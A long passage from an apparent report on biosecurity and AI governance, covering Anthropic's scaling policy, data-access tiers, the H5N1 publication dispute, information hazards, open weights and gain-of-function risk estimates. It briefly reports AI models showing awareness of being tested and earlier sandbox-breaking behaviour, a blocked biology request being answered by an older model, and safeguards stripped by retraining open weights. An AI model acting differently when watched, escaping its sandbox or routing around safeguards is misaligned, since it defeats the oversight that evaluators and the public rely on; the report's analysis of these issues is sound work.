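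Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, whether or not a government had compromised them, according to its list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past the classifiers, and that few employees could steal a model. This is reasonable if the worry is about novices, but it would still trouble a biosecurity officer, because the official account of the 2001 anthrax letters blames an insider.

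In 2026 Anthropic was still applying ASL-3 protections by that name to a newer model, Claude Opus 5.

### How the scheme stands in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the old version pushed the company to build better classifiers, but acknowledges that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected. It gives biology as an example. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

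The new policy keeps the ASL names for protections already in use. For future models, Anthropic no longer lists required controls, an approach it found too rigid, and instead describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make. It also separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own.

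Two thresholds now cover biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

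Anthropic treats its strongest models as past CB-1 and short of CB-2, though with less confidence than before. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said it was much less clear than for earlier models that the model fell short of CB-2, and thought that, without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 with "some uncertainty." In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the latest model had not crossed CB-2, but complained that such decisions come down to "vibes" and asked what result would have counted as crossing it. His question is fair, because outsiders have little to check if no one can describe the threshold in advance.

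The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less strict. For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It recommends a higher standard for the industry, a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not reliably defeat the safeguards or steal the weights. A laboratory that can't meet BSL-4 standards should not work with Ebola, but the policy allows Anthropic to go ahead without meeting the standard it recommends.

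*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another post by Mowshowitz, includes criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who objects that the rewrite abandoned the promise to slow down or stop regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic answers that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have adopted strong safeguards that it has not matched. Anthropic's argument has some merit, but a promise that depends on what competitors do gives less protection when competition is fiercest.

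The new approach has already had a test outside biology. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November Anthropic declared, based on what it expects of future models, that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop anything, and the company said it was evaluating the implications. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that later that month the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

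The level of protection now depends partly on the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical work can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. This is managed access, the release of sensitive tools or data only to vetted users, in graded tiers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a biology request, an older model answers it instead.

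The safeguards have also hindered legitimate science. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar subjects such as virology. Virologists need to work on dangerous viruses, so a vetting program matters more to them than a better filter.

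### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, but neither used the biosafety numbering. In OpenAI's April 2025 version, the "High" threshold covers a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The "Critical" threshold covers a model that could let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole process without human involvement. The threshold in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covers a model that would help people with low to medium resources enough to increase the expected harm on a severe scale.

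All three companies thus try to identify the point at which a model lets people make weapons they otherwise could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the developers that strengthened their biological safeguards as a precaution in 2025. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks like these became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

### Grading the data

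Some biologists would apply safety levels to the data used to train biological AI models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. The proposal develops an appeal that came out of the 2025 Asilomar meeting and was endorsed by more than 100 researchers.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sorts pathogen data by the abilities a model could gain from them, such as predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily. Data at the lowest level, BDL-0, would stay open to everyone. Each higher level would keep the restrictions of the level below and add more, with the strictest reserved for data most likely to give a model a dangerous ability. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the controls to those on sensitive health records and reports that the people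 proposing them want most biological data to remain open.

Others have proposed related schemes. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes grading the finished tools and explains how to decide who is a legitimate user. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access for American biological data, partly because the data are scattered across systems that don't work together. Judd also sees controls as a way to make the data more useful.

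Grading data can help most before the data become public. Much pathogen data is already on open servers around the world, and the user who restored the missing viruses to Evo 2 did not need anyone's permission. For new experiments, a funder or journal can still decide how to release the results.

The main drawback would be delay in an emergency. The post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked early in the pandemic. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and vaccine developers began work from it within days. A data scheme that delayed such a release could do more harm than the misuse it was meant to prevent, so it would need a fast exemption for outbreaks, with somebody on call to grant it.

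### Where the comparison breaks down

Biosafety levels depend on what scientists know about a microbe, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Anthropic made this point around the UK's 2023 AI summit by asking people to imagine a new car that might unexpectedly grow a rocket booster. The biologists of 1975 had a similar problem, because no one had seen the organisms they wanted to make. AI Safety Levels are more like the biologists' early, provisional rules than modern biosafety levels, but AI developers have less time to learn because a stronger model arrives every few months.

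Testing AI models also raises a problem that testing microbes doesn't, since bacteria on a plate grow or fail to grow regardless of who is watching. Help Net Security reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of other recent Claude models. According to Anthropic, this makes the two models' behavior in real use harder to predict.

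A more basic difference is that biosafety levels protect against accidents by people who generally want to avoid them, while the ASL-3 safeguards have to withstand thieves and users who are trying to defeat them. The rules on select agents are a better precedent here because they control who may possess a pathogen.

Theft of model weights is harder to deal with than theft of microbes because weights are easier to copy. A thief can grow many vials of microbes from one, but this takes skill and equipment. A copied set of weights is identical to the original and runs on any suitable computers, without the developer's classifiers. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data are a sensible response and a form of physical containment, of a sort, but the company cites a RAND finding that defending weights against the most capable states is not currently possible. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next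 AI model to January* that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

Outsiders can also inspect a laboratory more easily than a model. They can measure the airflow and count the vials. After the H5N1 mistake, the Agriculture Department's inspection service produced its own report on the CDC's influenza laboratory. The biosafety manual is only guidance, but funding conditions and the select agent rules give inspectors some power. AI companies mostly decide who may inspect their models and what the public may read. Zinner recounts that the evaluator METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to the unredacted text, and concluded that the public version understated how much AI progress had sped up.

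Anthropic's policy calls for outside bodies, rather than developers alone, to decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are adequate. Amodei's November proposal, as Mathur describes it, would require testing by government agencies or licensed organizations and let regulators block a model's training, internal use, or release. Federal officials already have a comparable power to suspend the registration of laboratories that hold select agents.

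## Whether to publish dangerous findings, and to whom

Safety levels are meant to keep a microbe in its laboratory or a model's weights on a company's computers. They do little about knowledge that researchers choose to publish. Since 2001 biologists, editors and officials have argued over whether some results should stay unpublished. In 2011 a US advisory board proposed a compromise in which the conclusions would be published and the details given only to people who needed them. The plan failed within months, largely for practical reasons. AI researchers have since tried the same idea with somewhat more success.

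### Mousepox, the editors' statement and the 1918 virus

Around 2000, Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Australia were trying to turn the mousepox virus into a contraceptive to control wild mice. They added a gene that affects the immune system, but the altered virus killed mice instead, including genetically resistant and vaccinated ones. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers feared that a similar change might let smallpox overcome its vaccine.

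The researchers sought advice before publishing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* recounts that two committees had reviewed the project before it began. The proposal mentioned that a virus lethal to mice was possible but unlikely, and neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment. After getting the result, Jackson and Ramshaw consulted two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress it. The head of their research agency asked the Australian government, which did not object and found no breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, though the convention does not cover journal articles.

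The Journal of Virology published the paper in February 2001. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that the government thought publication safer mainly because another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realizing what could result. Critics replied that information about altering smallpox could only endanger people. Two scientists at the same institution objected more to the experiment than to the paper because they thought anyone could have predicted the outcome.

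Other experts welcomed the warning because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough, and it encouraged work on drugs. CIDRAP's *Scientists research antidotes to super mousepox virus* (2003) describes how a team in St. Louis modified mousepox in a similar way and found two combinations of treatments that protected mice from it. This is decent evidence that publication helped defenders, though the team had to recreate the hazard to find the treatments.

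*The Dilemmas of Dual-use Research* (Rappert, 2007) traces how the mousepox work became the standard example of research that could be used to cause harm. George Poste, a former head of research at the drug company SmithKline Beecham, cited it soon after the anthrax letters when he said that biology must "lose its innocence." He wanted what he called "constrained knowledge," in which no research is forbidden but the public cannot see certain kinds of data. This is close to what people now call managed access.

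Poste was also one of 32 people who signed the journal editors' statement of February 2003. In *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*, the Journal Editors and Authors Group (2003) accepted that some information is too risky to publish, but admitted that nobody could yet define it. The group said that if an editor concluded that the likely harm outweighed the benefit, the authors should change the paper or the journal should reject it. It also wanted papers to contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work. These aims conflict in the hardest cases, because the details colleagues need to check a result also let other people repeat it.

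The signatories included the editors of *Nature* and *Science*, as well as Eckard Wimmer, whose laboratory had synthesized poliovirus the year before. Few other journals followed them. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* (Morse, 2025) cites a 2011 survey of 155 journals, of which 12 had a written policy on dual-use papers and nine had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years.

The system's first big test was the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. *Nature* published its genome on October 6, 2005. Government and university scientists had also rebuilt the virus, and the next day *Science* published a description of it and its effects on mice. CIDRAP's *Scientists recreate 1918 flu virus, see parallels with H5N1* reports that the NSABB reviewed both papers and unanimously supported publication. The heads of the CDC and the National Institute of Allergy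 and Infectious Diseases argued that publishing the results would draw more scientists into preventing a pandemic, at a time when H5N1 bird flu was evolving. According to American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known*, last-minute worries at government agencies nearly stopped publication anyway.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 5.0* summarizes an editorial in *Science* by the Nobel laureate Phillip Sharp, who saw the process as reassuring evidence that the system worked. Some researchers thought nobody should revive an extinct virus, while others accepted the experiment but wanted the sequence kept private. In *A recipe for destruction*, the technologists Kurzweil and Joy (2005) compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They wanted scientific organizations to agree internationally on limits to such publications.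 The Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil & Joy protest risky (natural) nanomachine recipe publication* quotes their call for a new Manhattan Project to develop defenses.

No one is known to have misused either the mousepox paper or the 1918 genome. That is only weak evidence that the editors were right to publish them, because even a bad decision to publish would probably do no harm in most decades. The danger from a published genome also grows as DNA synthesis gets cheaper, and nobody can withdraw the genome.

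### The H5N1 papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, based at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had separately reached a similar result with a different virus. NIH had funded both teams.

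Researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people when they study how flu spreads. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, although any unreported mild cases would lower that figure. It rarely spread between people. Before these experiments, nobody knew whether the virus could become airborne among mammals. The answer was useful to officials deciding how much to spend on vaccines, but the papers also described how to make the virus airborne.

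The viruses were less frightening than the first reports suggested. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* notes that Kawaoka's virus did not kill the ferrets and that existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's team reported that its virus spread less well than seasonal flu and caused milder disease, and that earlier exposure to seasonal flu protected the animals. No one knew how either virus would behave in people.

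Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The government asked the NSABB to review both, and in December 2011 it relayed the board's unanimous advice to publish the main conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In an article included in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members judged the potential harm unusually large and acknowledged that nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before. The public mood was similar, and *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites a New York Times editorial that warned of "an engineered doomsday."

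On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals. They still thought the work was safe and important, but wanted time for public discussion. US agencies said they would observe the pause too. According to Epstein, the researchers extended the pause until January 2013, by which time they thought some countries had suitable conditions in place.

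In February the World Health Organization (WHO) gathered a small group of flu and public health experts, who recommended publishing both papers in full once a campaign had explained them to the public. The authors presented new data at the meeting and then revised their manuscripts. The NSABB met again on March 29 and 30, read the new versions and heard a classified briefing. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some further scientific clarification.

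The majority concluded that the revised papers would not soon let anyone make a virus that was both airborne and highly lethal. They also thought that the results could help health workers spot dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that redaction could damage cooperation with other countries. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's virus was airborne and apparently as harmful as the strain it came from, so his paper would be directly useful to an attacker. They also doubted the benefits, because viruses in nature might evolve along other paths and surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

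The two sides therefore disagreed more about facts than principle, mainly about how dangerous the virus was and how good the surveillance was. One dissenter wrote to NIH that the process itself was flawed. The board did not say how much weight it gave each of its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the new data persuaded it or its first plan had proved unworkable.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Before Fouchier's paper appeared, the Dutch government said he needed an export licence to send it to the journal in Washington, because it regarded the manuscript as sensitive technology under European export rules. Fouchier said at first that he would publish without a licence, then applied under protest and received one in April 2012. His institution challenged the requirement, but a Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the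 licence because the work had a practical aim and so did not count as basic research. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether he had needed a licence.

### Why redaction failed

The board first planned to cut the details from a manuscript and give them only to flu researchers and health officials with a legitimate need. Cutting them would take an afternoon, but the government could not carry out the second step because no system existed for sharing the details.

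According to the Congressional Research Service, a system for sharing sensitive findings only with approved people would have needed someone to define which information was sensitive, store it, and decide who could see it, including researchers who entered the field later. It would also have needed a penalty for passing the information on and a way to send it across borders. The Department of Health and Human Services concluded that such a system could not be set up for these two papers. In March the board, including its dissenters, still called for one.

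American policy made it harder to find a middle course between open publication and secrecy. A 1985 presidential directive holds that the results of fundamental research should circulate freely unless the government classifies them. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that classification was impractical here because both teams had done the work in ordinary, unclassified laboratories. Export controls were the remaining option, but American research is exempt from them partly because the government does not review it for security before publication. A university that accepted such a review could therefore need export licences even to let its foreign staff take part.

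WHO's objection was that some countries where H5N1 circulates might stop sending samples to foreign laboratories if American officials decided who could read the results. These countries send samples under a 2011 international agreement and expect to share in the benefits in return. Losing their samples could have made a natural pandemic harder to anticipate, although the redaction was meant to reduce the risk of a man-made one.

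It also came late, since Fouchier had already described the work at a conference, reviewers had read the manuscripts, and anyone following the dispute could learn which experiments to look for. The government also had no power over the journals. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment, which favored full publication, and its editors said they would not consider redacting papers or limiting their readership in future. *Science*'s editors supported an international system for giving access to people with a need to know.

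Redaction failed here for reasons mostly specific to 2012, so the case does not prove that selective sharing can't work. It does suggest that people have to set up a way to share findings selectively before they need it. Redaction also would not have satisfied the many scientists and security experts who, as the National Academies point out, opposed the work because they thought the experiments were unsafe, whoever read the papers. Their concern led to the later attempts to estimate the risk of a laboratory escape.

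### Information hazards

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem a general name, "information hazard", meaning a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Because the information is true, the usual remedy for harmful speech, correcting it, doesn't apply.

Lewis and colleagues made the definition usable for biologists. They first ask how much a finding adds to what is already public. Most projects need several pieces of knowledge, so a single piece matters less while others are missing, and the hardest piece to discover matters most. That piece may be a practical skill rather than a result. They also suggest asking what an attacker lacks, since information is more dangerous if it can replace money, equipment or talent.

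Whether to publish a dangerous finding depends on who the attackers are. Publishing something easy to discover adds little risk if the worry is a few sophisticated governments, because they probably know it already. If the worry is a large number of unskilled people, even an easily discovered fact may be worth keeping quiet, because many of them would never find it alone. By the same reasoning, a developer who says that a chatbot only repeats what is in textbooks has a good answer to worries about governments but a weak one to worries about unskilled attackers.

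Publicizing a danger in order to prevent it also carries some risk of encouraging it. Lewis and colleagues cite historical accounts that Japan inferred from the interwar treaty against germ warfare that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and that American talk about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own program.

Secrecy can also do harm, as a case involving botulinum toxin shows. In 2013 researchers reported a new type that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. But this also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. The mistake went uncorrected until some of them received the bacterium and found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing antitoxin worked.

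The term is useful for naming a risk but not for deciding what to do about it. Publishing the H5N1 findings might have helped an attacker, but withholding them might have left health workers not knowing what to look for. Lewis and colleagues recommend releasing information in whatever way helps defenders most relative to attackers, which in some cases means releasing all of it. They also urge scientists to consider how to release their findings before doing an experiment, though they cite the synthesis of horsepox as a sign that the system still sometimes fails.

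### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several well-meaning laboratories independently make the same dangerous discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has to judge this for itself, and one is likely to be more optimistic than the rest. If it publishes, the finding becomes public whatever the others decide. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

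Suppose ten groups each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%, eight times the chance for a single group. With twenty groups, the chance that at least one publishes rises to about 64%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. A scientist who would publish when others with the same finding have stayed silent should suspect that they have overestimated the value of publishing. The paper proposes that scientists in this position rely less on their own judgment by sharing and discussing their evidence, deferring to a vote or an institution, or, if they can't communicate, setting themselves a higher bar for publishing. If publication required two of the ten groups to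 decide for it independently, the chance of a mistake would fall from 40% to about 9%.

The 40% figure holds only if the groups make their mistakes independently. Real scientists don't, because they train in the same places, read the same papers and ask the same experts for advice, as the mousepox team did. If all ten groups always made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one errs would be only 5%, the same as for one group. If half of each group's 5% came from a shared error and the rest were independent, the chance would be about 25%. The curse therefore weakens as groups think more alike, but talking to colleagues doesn't correct the errors they share.

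The 5% is also invented, and it would be hard to replace with a measured figure. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a frightening result, destroyed their virus stocks and told no one. If the stories are true, nobody knows how many groups have withheld findings.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If a useful paper needs approval from ten reviewers and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that someone blocks it is again 40%. Giving everyone a veto therefore replaces the risk of publishing a dangerous paper with the risk of blocking a useful one. A majority vote, which the NSABB used in 2012, avoids both problems, but it does nothing about journals and researchers who never consult the board.

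Many biologists would reject the example's starting point, that publication does more harm than good. According to Rappert, Gerald Fink, of the Fink report, argued that open communication offers the best security because defenses depend on the same fast-moving science. Others fear that censorship would drive worrying research underground. The case for openness is persuasive for most biology, because defenders far outnumber attackers and can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of. It is less persuasive when a finding helps attackers at once and a defense would take years. A group with such a finding can withhold it and still publish later, but it can't undo publication.

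### A tiered release that worked

Thirteen years after the NSABB asked for a way to share sensitive details, a team led by Microsoft used one. Bruce Wittmann, Tessa Alexanian and colleagues found in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the software DNA companies use to check orders often missed them. The team did the study entirely on computers, without making any of the proteins.

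The researchers handled the problem the way security engineers handle a flaw in a computer system. They told the makers of the screening software in confidence, worked with them on a fix, and published in *Science* in October 2025 only after the fix was in use. The updated software caught an average of about 97% of the designs most likely to work like the originals.

The paper describes the problem and the repair, but leaves out the data and code that would be most useful to an attacker. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds these in tiers by how hazardous they are. Researchers who want them have to say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. Biosecurity experts review the requests, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to maintain the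 arrangement, which allows for lowering restrictions later or passing the material to another organization.

This arrangement settles most of the questions that made redaction unworkable in 2012. A named organization stores the material, outside experts choose the recipients, and no government controls access. The case was also easier than H5N1. The people who most needed the details were a few screening companies, which already had them, and no country had contributed virus samples in exchange for the results. The team had planned for secrecy from an early stage, so no one had revealed the findings in a conference talk.

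The arrangement has weak points. A signed agreement will not stop a recipient determined to leak, and a government could set up a respectable-looking applicant. It also depended on the team choosing to restrict its own work. Another group could find the same flaw and post everything online, as the unilateralist's curse would suggest. Morse cites a study that found that only 68% of preprint servers, where scientists post papers before peer review, screened submissions at all, and not all of that screening was for security.

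### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Developers can apply a kind of redaction to a biological AI model by leaving hazardous data out of its training. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the DNA model's training data, and reported that it performed poorly on those viruses as a result. EvolutionaryScale similarly removed data on viruses and certain toxins from the training data for the open version of its protein model ESM3.

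Leaving this data out of training affects most users little, since someone studying crop genes or human disease may never notice the gap. It mainly hinders virologists, as Anthropic's biology filters do. A developer could train a second version on the full data for vetted laboratories, but this takes money and staff that many academic teams don't have.

The protection is also weak when developers publish the model itself, as the user who restored Evo 2's missing data showed. James Black, Moritz Hanke and colleagues tested such retraining in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) and found that it restored some of the missing ability. Leaving the data out makes misuse slower and more expensive, and it may stop people who lack the skill to retrain a model. It is unlikely to stop an expert, the kind of user Sandbrink worried about with biological design tools.

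Results for language models are more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of several small models. The models kept their general abilities, and the missing knowledge was hard to restore even with a lot of further training. But they could still use such information when someone supplied it with the question, for example from a web search, so filtering helps least with AI systems that look things up themselves.

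### Open weights

A model has open weights when its developer lets anyone download them. Releasing weights is like publishing a paper in that nobody can reverse it. Users can escape the developer's controls and retrain their copies for purposes the developer ruled out. A journal can at least correct or retract an article after people have read it, but a developer who finds a dangerous ability after release can do nothing about the copies already downloaded.

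Supporters of open weights make much the same case as supporters of open publication. Outside researchers can examine the model and find its flaws, scientists without much money can use it, and hospitals can run it on patient records without sending the records to a company. No single firm decides who may do research. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argued that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning what an open model adds to the dangers of existing technology such as search engines. It found that most studies of misuse had not measured this.

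The US government largely agreed. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but that the government should watch for risks and prepare to act. A year later the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to release open models.

OpenAI tried to measure the marginal risk before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues, describes how the company trained one of the models to be as capable as possible on biological threats, as an attacker might. The trained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and only slightly better than open models that anyone could already download. OpenAI took this as support for release.

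Testing the worst case is clearly better than testing a model with its safeguards in place, because users of an open model can remove them. Comparing a new model with the best open one is more questionable. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only a little to what is already available, but each release raises the baseline for the next comparison. Many small additions could add up to a large one without anyone deciding to release a dangerous model. Lewis and colleagues noticed the same pattern in biology, where new findings tend to build gradually on what is already public. A fixed threshold would avoid the problem, but only if it applied to every developer able to build such a model, including those in other countries.

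## Weighing the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research

Opponents of the H5N1 experiments who feared a laboratory escape asked whether scientists should do such work at all. Both sides tried to answer by estimating the risks and benefits, and two published estimates of the risk differed by a factor of about 40 million.

### One term with several meanings

Part of the difficulty was that "gain-of-function" is a broad term. To a biologist, it can mean any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, so it covers a bacterium engineered to make insulin as well as a flu virus that spreads more easily. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH and the CDC, used the term inconsistently. Its *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (October 2014) described gain-of-function studies as research that improves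 a pathogen's ability to cause disease. The next month, in a set of questions and answers, HHS widened the term to any modification that gives a biological agent new or enhanced activity.

Because "gain-of-function" was used in two senses, people could easily misunderstand each other. Defenders of the research could point to vaccine makers, who work with flu strains altered to grow well, while critics usually meant a handful of projects. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security expert Thomas Inglesby counted more than 250 active NIH projects with influenza, SARS, MERS or coronavirus in their titles. (MERS, Middle East respiratory syndrome, is a coronavirus disease related to SARS.) NIH at first identified 18 projects that might fall under a pause. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred the term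 "potential pandemic pathogens" for microbes likely both to harm people and to spread efficiently among them.

Epstein thinks the ambiguity complicated American policy and public debate for the next decade. Gillum reports that many experts now find the term "gain-of-function" inaccurate and unhelpful, but the government's 2026 policy still uses it.

### Surveillance and vaccines

Supporters expected the experiments to improve surveillance by showing health officials which changes to look for in wild viruses, and officials did use the results this way. CDC scientists reported sending teams to Cambodia after finding such changes in H5N1 samples there. They also looked for such changes to judge the threat from H7N9, another bird flu, which began killing people in China in 2013.

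Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that this improved anyone's decisions. The effect of a genetic change depends on the rest of the virus, and changes from the ferret experiments did not reliably have the same effect, even in other H5N1 viruses. The 2009 pandemic flu strain lacked a marker that the CDC scientists considered important. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, pointed out that surveillance relying on this marker might have directed attention to the wrong viruses. Nobody has identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began, so officials can't check whether the markers point to the right strains.

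Supporters of the research argued that early warning would give vaccine manufacturers time to prepare. But some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the ferret experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the results had changed anyone's preparations. They accepted that only an experiment could prove that H5N1 could become transmissible among ferrets, but argued that responsible governments should have been planning for an H5N1 pandemic without such proof.

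They also objected to the way supporters counted benefits. Money spent on making a virus transmissible cannot be spent on other flu research, so the benefits should be compared with what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Basic research does bring benefits nobody can foresee, as supporters often said, but safer research brings them too, so they are no reason to choose the dangerous kind. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, based a similar argument on the Nuremberg Code, the standard for experiments on people written after the Second World War. The code allows a risk to human life only if the humanitarian benefit is large enough and no safer method could achieve it.

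The case for benefits was stronger for coronaviruses. A government-commissioned study later found that scientists needed some gain-of-function methods to develop animals that get sick the way people do, and to check that a weakened vaccine virus could not regain its strength. These uses differ greatly from making bird flu airborne, which is a good reason to judge experiments separately.

### Two statements in July 2014

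After the anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 lapses at federal laboratories came to light in 2014, scientists on both sides organized. On July 14 the Cambridge Working Group (2014), whose 18 original signatories included Lipsitch and Inglesby, called for curtailing the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks and benefits. The group said that incidents with regulated pathogens occurred more than twice a week in American laboratories. It proposed a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point.

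A group called Scientists for Science answered two weeks later. Its 36 founding signatories included Fouchier and Kawaoka, who had led the H5N1 experiments. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, the signatories were confident that laboratories could do the work safely. They thought well-run, well-staffed laboratories protected the public better than limits on which experiments could be done. They also rejected the comparison with Asilomar, because recombinant DNA had been almost unregulated in 1975, whereas several sets of rules already covered dangerous pathogens.

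The groups agreed on more than their statements suggest. Both wanted a meeting, and Scientists for Science suggested that a neutral body such as the National Academy of Sciences should hold it. Two members of the Cambridge group, Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, also defended the scientific value of the H5N1 experiments in print that year. The groups disagreed mainly about what should happen before the meeting and whether calculating the risks and benefits could settle anything. Scientists for Science warned that risks and benefits are hard to assess accurately because results are often unexpected and build up over time. The warning is fair, but it also applies to the group's own confidence in the work.

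### The calculation

In December 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby published an example of the calculation they wanted. They treated risk as probability times consequence and multiplied three quantities.

The estimate of the chance of a laboratory infection came from US reports on select agents. Between 2004 and 2010, workers in BSL-3 laboratories caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year.

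They used computer models to estimate the chance that one infection would spread widely. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) had simulated an escape, and Lipsitch and Inglesby drew a figure of roughly 10 to 20% from it. Simpler models gave anything from 5 to 60%, and they used this wider range. Multiplying 0.2% by each end of the range gives an estimated chance of 0.01% to about 0.1%, or between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, that a year of such work in one laboratory would start a pandemic.

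These small chances accumulate across laboratories and years. Ten laboratories working for ten years make 100 laboratory-years. If the chance of causing a pandemic is 0.01% per laboratory-year, the chance of at least one pandemic is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. If it is 0.1% per laboratory-year, the chance of at least one is about 9.5%.

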